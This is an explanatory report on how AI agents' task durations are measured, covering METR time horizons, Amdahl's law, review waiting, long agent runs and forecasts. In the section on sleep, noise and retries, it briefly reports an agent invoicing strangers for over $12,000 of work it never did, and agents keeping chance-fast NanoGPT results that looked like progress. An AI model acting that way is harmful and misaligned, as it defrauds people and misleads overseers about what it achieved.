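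Lijo re-analysed the public data and found that the result depends on what one averages. The same issues give a slowdown of 19% or 24%, or 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the two groups. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The range is wide because each issue was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. A 19% average slowdown is compatible with AI helping a little on most issues and causing long delays on a few.

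Lijo also objects to judging AI only by how long a task takes. If an agent saves a developer 30 minutes per task, but one task in ten lets through a bug that takes six hours to repair, repairs take an average of 36 minutes per task, which is more than the agent saves. The trial's main result doesn't count such later work, or any later benefit if the code made with AI was better.

The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes early-2025 tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially, but the follow-up study couldn't reliably measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks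 the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show.

The other difficulty was that many developers had begun to run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer starts three tasks at nine and finishes them all at noon, each has taken three hours, but the developer has averaged one task per hour. A trial that times each task separately would miss this gain. METR has since been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

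## Why do real projects last longer than the hours of work in them?

A project's calendar duration includes the hours when people work on it and the hours when work is on hold. Waiting often takes up most of the time, and an agent that only speeds up the work doesn't shorten the waiting.

A hypothetical project lasts 30 working days, or six weeks, and contains 40 hours of labour. At eight hours a day, it lasts 240 working hours, and nobody is working on it for 200 of them. If an agent cuts the labour from 40 hours to four, the project gets shorter by at most 36 working hours, or four and a half days, so it still takes at least 25 and a half working days.

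Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *ADEMM*, describe a measure of this called flow efficiency, which is the time spent actively working on a task divided by the total time until it is finished. The invented project has a flow efficiency of 17%. With the agent, the project finishes sooner, but its flow efficiency falls to 2% because almost all the remaining time is waiting.

### Where the time goes

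A METR baseliner works on one task and stops the clock for breaks, while an employee has other duties as well. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how they had spent their last working week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of it, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. The rest went to eleven other activities, including following security rules, supporting customers and setting up software.

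Coding, debugging and design take up about ten hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, a job that needs 40 hours of this work takes almost four weeks, even with no waiting for other people. If testing and other development work raise the share to 40%, the job takes two and a half weeks. These figures are rough, since only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security campaign. But an earlier breakdown, which *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) uses for comparison, is not very different, with coding taking 17% of a typical day, meetings 15% and email 10%.

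Meetings also make people hard to reach. Employees at one international company spent an average of 16 hours and 36 minutes a week in scheduled and unscheduled meetings, according to *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020). Developers and testers spent about two hours a day in meetings, while managers reported about 27 hours a week. Managers therefore have little free time to approve work, which delays projects that need their approval.

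Finished code then waits for review. Developers usually submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before it joins the project. In company projects on GitHub, a pull request typically waited 54 minutes for its first review and took an hour and 36 minutes to merge, according to *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) quotes looser guidance from Google that developers should expect feedback within "24 (working) hours", which could mean one working day or three. Even if it means one, ten changes that each have to wait for the one before could add two working weeks to a project, compared with two working days at the typical GitHub merge time.

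Companies measure such delays between different points. *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) uses "cycle time" for the period in which a task counts as in progress, and "lead time" for the whole period from request to completion, including any waiting. *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025) instead uses "cycle time" for the whole period from creating a ticket (a recorded request for work) to completing it. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Meta tracks only how long a change waits for reviewers. A team can therefore halve the time its tasks spend in progress while its customers wait almost as long as before.

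Flournoy and colleagues analysed 55,619 observations from 11,398 people at 216 organisations, all from 2022. People who coded on more days of the week completed their tickets sooner, but the effect was modest compared with the unexplained variation between people and between observations of the same person. If tickets stayed open mainly because someone was busy coding them, the link would probably be stronger. However, the data don't show how much of the variation comes from waiting, because tickets also differ in size.

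### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a program gains from running part of it on several processors. The same rule applies to any process in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, and everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

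In the 30-day project, labour is a sixth of the time (f = 1/6) and the agent does it ten times as fast (s = 10), so S is about 1.18. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1 / (1 − f), which is 1.2 here. An agent that did the labour instantly would save only another half day.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code accounts for 25% to 35% of software development, with the rest going to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. By Amdahl's law, development would then be at most 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast even if coding and testing took no time.

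If several parts speed up by different amounts, the formula becomes

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

where each *w* is a part's share of the original time and each *s* is its own speed-up, as *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) shows. Suppose the agent does the labour ten times as fast and the organisation also halves the waiting. The 30-day project then takes 13 days, and S is 2.3. Halving the waiting saves 100 working hours, almost three times as much as the agent does.

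Both formulas assume that the parts happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to chip design, points out that real work isn't strictly sequential. Its duration depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If the 40 hours of labour happen while the project is waiting for an approval, speeding them up may save no calendar time.

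### Do agents change the waiting?

Agents can make the queues longer. GitHub reported that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The paper also cites data from 22,000 developers, analysed by Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long, and 31% more pull requests went through without any review.

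An earlier Faros study, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* summarizes, found that teams with high AI use completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. Their review times were 91% longer, and organisation-wide lead times didn't measurably improve. Faros sells to companies that worry about such problems, and other things may have changed between its periods of low and high AI use. Still, one would expect longer queues when the amount of code doubles without a matching increase in reviewers.

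Data from public projects seem to show the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only a negligible difference. Some of the agents' early speed probably came from skipping review. At the start of the period, over half of their merged pull requests had no review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, compared with about 14% for people.

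These results are compatible with Faros's. Agents' and people's pull requests wait for the same reviewers, so a large increase in new code can delay both by similar amounts. Public projects may also work differently from companies.

Plandek, another vendor, reports in its *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* that teams working fully with agents cut their cycle time by 16% in six months but their "lead time to value" by only 4%. The figures fit Amdahl's law if cycle time made up about a quarter of lead time and the rest didn't change.

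A team can also deliver more without delivering any single change sooner. DORA, a Google Cloud research group that surveys software teams, found in 2025 that greater AI use was associated with a small improvement in the amount of software delivered, according to TechTarget. If a team works on twice as many changes at once and each still takes three weeks, it delivers twice as much, but a customer still waits three weeks for a change.

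### Six weeks for eight hours of agent work

Experiments and outside organisations can hold up research even more than reviewers do. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, ran an exercise in which three METR researchers planned two days of work as if they had agents with a 200-hour time horizon. Kwa then sketched the schedule of a possible future project, a paper on whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. These are the steps that determine its length:

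| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| A researcher develops the idea and writes a design | 2 |
| METR's leadership gives provisional approval | 2 |
| METR waits for access to an unreleased model, fine-tunes public models and runs the first tests, all in parallel | 10 |
| An agent runs the tests on the unreleased and fine-tuned models | 2 |
| The researcher examines the results | 2 |
| The researcher and an agent write the paper | 2 |
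| METR's leadership reviews it | 5 |
| The AI company reviews it | 14 |
| METR reviews it again | 3 |
| **Total** | **42** |

The agent's work, such as writing the test software and analysing the results, adds only about eight hours, not counting the time the tests run. Review and approval take 24 of the 42 days, waiting for access and experiments takes 12, and the researcher's work takes six. Kwa puts the ratio of bottlenecks to agent work at well over 100 to 1, including nights and weekends. In working hours, it is about 30 to 1.

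Speeding up one step doesn't always shorten the project, because the project's length depends on its critical path. If the AI company gave access in five days instead of ten, the project would take just as long, because fine-tuning the public models also takes ten days. But if the company halved its 14-day review, the project would finish a week earlier.

Kwa doesn't expect future schedules to look exactly like this, since people will adapt to the new bottlenecks. Researchers could start long experiments before they know whether they need them. Tom Cunningham, who took part in the exercise, suggested that agents could predict a reviewer's comments, so the researcher could deal with them before asking for a review. In Kwa's schedule, good predictions might make the last three-day review unnecessary, but they wouldn't remove the AI company's two weeks unless the company changed its procedure.

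Researchers could also run several projects at once. Most participants thought they had done one to two weeks' work in the two simulated days, or three to five times as much as they would have with the agents of February 2026. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated this estimate. Even if it is right, it measures how much work a researcher completes, and each project could still take six weeks.

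### Active time and elapsed time

Experiments on how much AI speeds people up can measure either the time they spend working or the time until the result is ready. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that measured working time. Every participant tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

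Both groups had an AI model, so the 1.8 is the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not over working without AI. It also doesn't mean the result was ready 1.8 times sooner. Suppose each group also had to wait 12 hours for test runs, during which the participants did something else. The Opus 4.6 group would need 20 hours in total and the Fable 5 group 16.4, so the Fable 5 group would finish only 1.2 times sooner. If Fable 5 needed fewer test runs, the difference would be larger.

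Active time is the better measure of how much a researcher can do in a week, because they can work on other projects while waiting. Elapsed time matters more to someone who needs the result before starting the next step.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, had difficulty timing developers who ran several agents at once. A fixed task with a fixed allowance of active hours also avoids some of this difficulty, but it does not show how people divide those hours. METR noted in January that converting time horizons into a research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand.

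### Can a long project be split up?

Organisations also shorten long projects by dividing the work among several people. A project with 2,000 hours of labour takes one person a year, and few companies would wait that long if five people could finish it in a few months. Large projects tend to need more skills than one person has, too.

Cotra argued in March 2026 that very long tasks differ in kind from short ones because they are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test for an hour is nearly impossible to share. Writing a simple browser game takes about a day, and its parts are so interdependent that one person will probably finish it fastest. A month-long job, such as building an online shop, splits more easily. One developer can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock, and a written plan of how the pieces fit together helps even if one person does everything.

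Like Ngo, Cotra suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that none had to understand the whole project.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their written task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. That much planning would be far beyond an agent limited to 80-hour tasks, which are about two weeks of work. It would also limit how much time a larger team can save. If the work still takes six person-months after two months of planning, 12 people would need at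 least two and a half months in total, and no team could finish in less than two.

But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do much more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate. Cotra notes that agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. This is only partial evidence that agents can split up long work, because a precise specification already settles many of the questions that make splitting hard.

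### Team time

Cunningham proposed measuring a long task by a large team's calendar time, not by one person's hours. One of Cunningham's examples is counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*. This might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a few pages each could do it in a minute or two.

Cotra says that the time a large team would need ("team time") and the time one person would need ("solo time") had been very similar for METR's tasks, which took people up to about 20 hours, but could soon diverge rapidly. Suppose a large team needs three weeks for a project that would take one person two months, and five weeks for one that would take a person a year. An agent that advanced from the first project to the second would have improved its horizon by less than one doubling in team time, but by more than two and a half doublings in solo time. Horizons in solo time would then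 grow faster and faster even if the agents' underlying progress stayed steady.

Frederick Brooks described in 1975 how adding people to a late software project increases the communication it needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts that this communication grows quadratically with team size. A team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so five people form 10 pairs and 20 people form 190.

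A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a project contains *W* hours of labour that divide evenly, and each person must spend *c* hours coordinating with every other member of the team. The project then takes

T = W/n + c(n − 1)

For a six-month project of 1,000 hours, with ten hours of coordination per colleague, the results are:

| People | Own share of the work | Coordination per person | Duration in working hours | Total labour |
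|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 40 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 50 | 190 | 240 | 4,800 |
| 40 | 25 | 390 | 415 | 16,600 |

In the model, ten people finish soonest, and 20 take as long as five. Real teams spend less time communicating by working in small groups, so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. But people who join late also have to learn the project first, as METR's contractors did, and the model doesn't include that time.

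Specifying "a large team" isn't enough to define a task's difficulty, because the team's time also depends on how much coordination it needs. With ten hours of coordination per colleague, the shortest possible duration is 190 hours. With one hour, the same work could be done in about 62 hours by a team of about 32. The best time for a team of AI agents may also differ from a human team's, because agents may need a very different amount of coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of AI agents gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and less than Amdahl's law allows even on tasks that split well.

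Team time would also be expensive to measure. METR reportedly paid specialists $200 to $350 an hour for its newest suite. At those rates, one attempt by the ten-person team would cost $380,000 to $665,000.

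## How long do agents run, and what does a long run show?

The time that people need for a project depends on the work and on how well they know it. An agent's run time also depends on the computers that serve the model. In simplified form:

run time = tokens generated / generation speed + tool time + waiting time

The tokens include everything the model writes, from its reasoning to the finished code. Tool time is how long the agent's commands take to run, such as those that compile or test a program. Waiting time is how long the agent waits for a person to answer a question or approve a step.

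Suppose an agent completes a task with a baseline time of ten hours. It writes 270,000 tokens, its tools run for 15 minutes, and it never has to wait for anyone. Two companies serve the same model at different speeds:

| | Fast service | Slow service |
|---|---|---|
| Generation speed | 100 tokens per second | 20 tokens per second |
| Time to write 270,000 tokens | 45 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Tool time | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
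| Run time | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Baseline time | 10 hours | 10 hours |

The agent takes the same steps on both services and produces the same result, so the three extra hours don't affect its time horizon. If the agent asked its user a question at night and got the answer eight hours later, the run would take nine hours on the fast service and 12 on the slow one.

Even a single company may serve a model at several speeds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a "Fast Mode" in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual. The same speedup would shorten the one-hour run in the example only to 33 minutes, because the tools would still take 15 minutes.

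### Run time in evaluations

Because of this variation, METR publishes only the general finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Many agents take fewer actions than an engineer and write code much faster.

The finding leaves out failed runs, which can last much longer. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs after one hour each, and in the other half keeps trying until an eight-hour limit stops it. Its successful runs average one hour, but all its runs together average four and a half hours.

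METR estimates that an evaluation should in theory take about a day, which gives a rough ceiling on the length of a single run. Even a run on one of the longest tasks, which take people at least 20 hours (two and a half working days), should fit within that day.

Each run has a limit on tokens and on time. If either limit is too low, a run that would have succeeded counts as a failure, and the agent's measured time horizon is too short. METR therefore checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens.

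In a July note on research costs, METR (2026) acknowledges that the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how many tokens, how much computing power for experiments or how much calendar time agents and people may use. This matters little if an agent stops making progress long before it has cost as much as a person. For example, a 24-hour task costs $3,600 in wages at $150 an hour. A higher limit won't help an agent that gets stuck after spending $100, but an agent that is still improving after $2,000 may pass or fail depending on the limit.

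### Run time in everyday use

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn, which ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the preceding months. The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the fall came partly from the user base doubling and partly from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

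Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If more capable models were the only cause, we would expect jumps. Anthropic thinks that experienced users were also learning to trust the agent with more, and that the product was improving. So turn length partly measures how much people let an agent do.

More capable models can also shorten turns, because they do the same work faster. Splitting a job among several agents has the same effect.

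A turn is often only part of a task. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks one and the agent continues, a new turn begins. A task that takes an agent three hours could therefore appear in the data as a dozen short turns.

Anthropic contrasts the 42 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The figures don't conflict, since an agent seven times as fast as a person would need about 41 minutes for a task that takes the person 4 hours 49 minutes.

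Later figures instead measure users' time or agents' total run time per day. Anthropic found in data up to April 2026 that people spent an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code. OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, up by nearly 88% since early April.

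The 71 hours in a day are agent-hours, which add up the time of agents running in parallel. That equals about three agents running day and night, or nine running throughout an eight-hour working day. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of users at other organisations never had two agents working at once, compared with 11% at OpenAI.

The total also depends on which pauses are counted. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes and remove longer ones, which mostly occur when an agent is waiting for its user. Under this rule, a 25-minute wait for approval may count as run time, while a two-hour test may be left out.

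OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users asked Codex in May for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times from the transcripts. The figure includes requests where the agent failed, and an agent might have needed only an hour for such a task. OpenAI's announcement of the paper puts human time and run time under one heading, "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks".

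By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of eight hours' run time each for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report. Before June, the ratio had been below one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, and cautions that the ratio doesn't mean one AI did three days of human work in a day. If OpenAI served its models at half the speed, the same work would take more agent-workdays.

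### The 7-hour, 24-hour and 30-hour claims

AI companies began to advertise long runs in 2025. Anthropic announced in May that Claude Opus 4 had worked for seven hours on a programming job at the Japanese internet company Rakuten. In September, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. OpenAI said in November that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

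All three runs were longer than METR's original estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The figures are compatible because the companies reported how long the agents ran, while METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people. The companies didn't say how long the same work would have taken a person, or how much of each run went to tests and repeated attempts. A 30-hour run could have completed a job that would take a person five hours or 200 hours.

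According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, how long an agent can keep running depends mostly on its harness, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and saves its progress. A good harness can call a model thousands of times over several days. The length of the tasks the agent can complete depends mostly on the model, which has to plan and recover from mistakes.

The coding company Factory described a harness of this kind in AI Council's conference listing *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026). One program, the orchestrator, breaks a project into features and starts a separate worker for each. Each worker starts with a clean context, which contains none of the earlier work. The system checks the results at each milestone. So a 16-day run doesn't require any model to keep track of 16 days of work. Factory sells this technology, and the listing is weak evidence of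 how well it works.

### A compiler and a browser

Early in 2026, Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if all 16 agents worked without a break. It cost just under $20,000 at list prices. A researcher built the tests and the loop that restarted the agents, then mostly left them alone. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran slowly and it relied on an existing compiler for one step.

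In January, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reported a larger experiment in which hundreds of agents wrote a web browser. Some planned, some wrote code, and others judged the results. Fortune (2026) describes the report as one of the first claims that AI had sustained a complex, open-ended software project for a week without human guidance, and says the project could have taken a human team months. Outside developers could not compile the published code at first. Cursor later fixed this, and the browser could display simple pages.

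Cotra estimates that such projects would take one person weeks or months, and thought in March that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. METR's estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is far shorter, at 12 hours. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A compiler has a published standard and existing test programs, so agents can check at every step whether their code works.

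### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

One of the best-documented long runs of 2026 produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but it leaves out steps that a mathematician can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language such as Lean, so a program can check it.

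People gave the agents very little help. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents also had a simplified 1990s version of Wiles's argument to follow, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

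The result is unusually easy to judge because software can check the proof. Lean and two independent checking programs accepted it. The proof is far less tidy than a person's would be. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of proofs, and it isn't in a form that could be added to Mathlib.

There is no good figure for the human time. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares the 11 days with mathematician Kevin Buzzard's five-year grant for the same goal. Buzzard leads the project, which is funded until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days, but it is the length of the grant, not the time worked. Many people contribute to the project, nobody has published their total hours, and they are formalising a more modern version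 of the proof.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a pause would have needed almost two years to write that many. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, they would have cost about $300,000, not including the tokens the agents read.

The agents could share this work because their platform, Prove2Me, tracked how the theorems depended on one another. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. The final proof uses about 29,500 theorems. Many were short tasks, but the agents also had to choose them and make them fit together.

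Earlier attempts without the platform failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the later success, which supports Osmani's point about harnesses. The 11 days don't seem to include the failed attempts, although those attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated text.

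The run is good evidence that agents can recover from errors. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent checked the criticism and dropped its planned approach. The agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Lean would have rejected the proof if a single false step had remained.

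The agents were much worse at predicting how long they would need. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take "1–3 weeks", but they finished it that evening. Perhaps their estimates were too long because most of a model's training data about how long such work takes describes people doing it.

Smaller projects can also run for days. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to run agents that took three days to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

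### Elapsed hours and agent-hours

The elapsed time of these projects gives little idea of how much work the agents did. The table below shows how many agent-hours each project would have used if all its agents had run throughout. Cursor's experiment had "hundreds" of agents and Anthropic's proof had "dozens", so the table uses assumed counts of 200 and 60.

| Project | Elapsed time | Agents | Agent-hours | Rough human estimate |
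|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 5,400 | Weeks or months for one person |
| Web browser | 1 week | 200 (assumed) | 33,600 | Months for a team |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 60 (assumed) | 15,800 | Years for a group |

The browser took the least elapsed time but probably the most agent-hours. Its 33,600 agent-hours would equal almost 17 working years. Ten people would work about 10,000 hours in six months, so the agents may well have used more hours than a human team would have. METR's finding that agents are several times faster than people comes from single agents on much shorter tasks and may not apply to the agent-hours of a large team.

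Agent-hours are a poor measure of work because they rise when the service is slow or agents sit idle. Cost is somewhat better, since list prices usually depend on the number of tokens. Udinmwen reports that agent use by OpenAI's heaviest users among researchers reached $23,000 a day. But an agent that repeats steps without making progress also uses tokens, so a high cost doesn't guarantee a useful result.

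### Sleep, noise and retries

An agent can run for days and do very little. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents, each using a different model, got $300 and a computer and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them paused for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. One agent invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. The seven agents earned nothing in a combined 504 hours of elapsed time.

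Another agent was busier but did no better. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app. It made 1,129 tool calls, about one every 77 seconds. It made some legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue.

Agents can also appear to make progress when they are making none. In its July note, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. The best training time at the starting point was about 86 seconds, and times varied slightly from run to run. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to be improving on it, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final versions. The agents had tried many changes and kept those that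 got a fast time by chance.

Agents with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people got more from a larger budget than the agents did. METR calculated how much money a person would need to achieve as much as the agent. After agents had spent more than $10,000 in total on computing and tokens, this amount was between $0 and $3,000. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of human work. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips, which the agents probably used inefficiently.

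In other cases, a long "run" is a series of separate jobs. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes an agent that starts five times a day, fixes problems in eight software projects and proposes changes. Holloran reviews and merges the changes, and the next session starts from the result. The roughly 750 sessions over five months show that the set-up is dependable, but none has to last longer than a few hours.

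Retries can make a weaker agent run longer than a stronger one. Suppose a task takes a person 24 hours, or three working days. An agent spends two hours on each attempt and keeps trying until a test confirms that its solution is correct. If 20% of its attempts succeed, it needs five attempts on average, or ten hours. A stronger agent that succeeds on 80% of its two-hour attempts needs two and a half hours on average.

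## Which duration do forecasts of multi-day agent work use, and how much does it matter?

The best-known forecasts of multi-day agent work use baseline time, although companies advertise how long their agents run. These forecasts predict when agents will succeed half the time at benchmark tasks that take a skilled outsider days, weeks or a month. OpenAI's goals also refer to human time, but it is unclear whose. The latest forecast by the group behind AI 2027 doesn't use task duration. Converting a forecast from one measure of duration to another can move its date by a month or by more than four years.

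### Forecasts in baseline time

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They wrote that within five years, AI systems would be able to automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month". They called the extrapolation naive and made it conditional on their results carrying over to real software work.

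OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A work month is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, which gives December 2028. But o3 was above the long-run trend, so starting from the trend line gives a later date.

Progress then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days (interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). Extrapolating that trend, they projected a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

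METR's trend line reaches 200 hours in July 2027, which implies about 43 hours in late November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a consistent report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the line starts at 43 hours then and only the doubling time varies within METR's interval, it reaches 200 hours between April and October 2027.

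Both Faisal and Newsroom America wrote that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months. That is close to the rate for models from 2024 onward, but METR's original headline figure, which it used for its 2025 projection, was almost seven months. Readers who compare 3.6 months with four instead of almost seven will miss most of the acceleration.

Cotra's January and March 2026 forecasts both measure tasks by the hours one human expert would take working alone, and both concern the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. In January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being above 15 hours and an 80% chance of it being below 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. By March, after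 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, the forecast had risen to over 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Naam summarizes its prediction as AIs that by 2027 can independently do work that would take people years. That early date relied on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

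METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is one kind of superexponential growth. Exponential and superexponential growth give similar dates for small increases in the horizon. Suppose the horizon starts at 43 hours, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 200 hours after 7.5 months, compared with eight months if every doubling took 3.6 months. It reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 16 months instead of 20.

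### Forecasts that leave the duration open

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work while a person directs it, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The "few days" are therefore the time a human would need, probably counted in eight-hour working days.

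The definition doesn't specify whether the skilled researcher already knows the project, or how often the system has to succeed. Because of the word "including", a system that completes only some of the tasks that take a few days would qualify. OpenAI's figures for October imply that agents working without help have a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If success keeps falling with task length at the same rate, they would complete about 17% of three-day tasks. The intern may well do better with human direction, which the definition allows.

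The original announcement, in October 2025, was vaguer. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was "plausible" to have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Neither phrase includes a duration. OpenAI has since described the researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, but it also didn't say how long the system's tasks would take a person.

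OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. At that rate, it would reach about 23 hours in March 2028, so agents would complete half of three-day tasks without help. OpenAI hasn't published the standard that would determine whether this makes them "legitimate" researchers.

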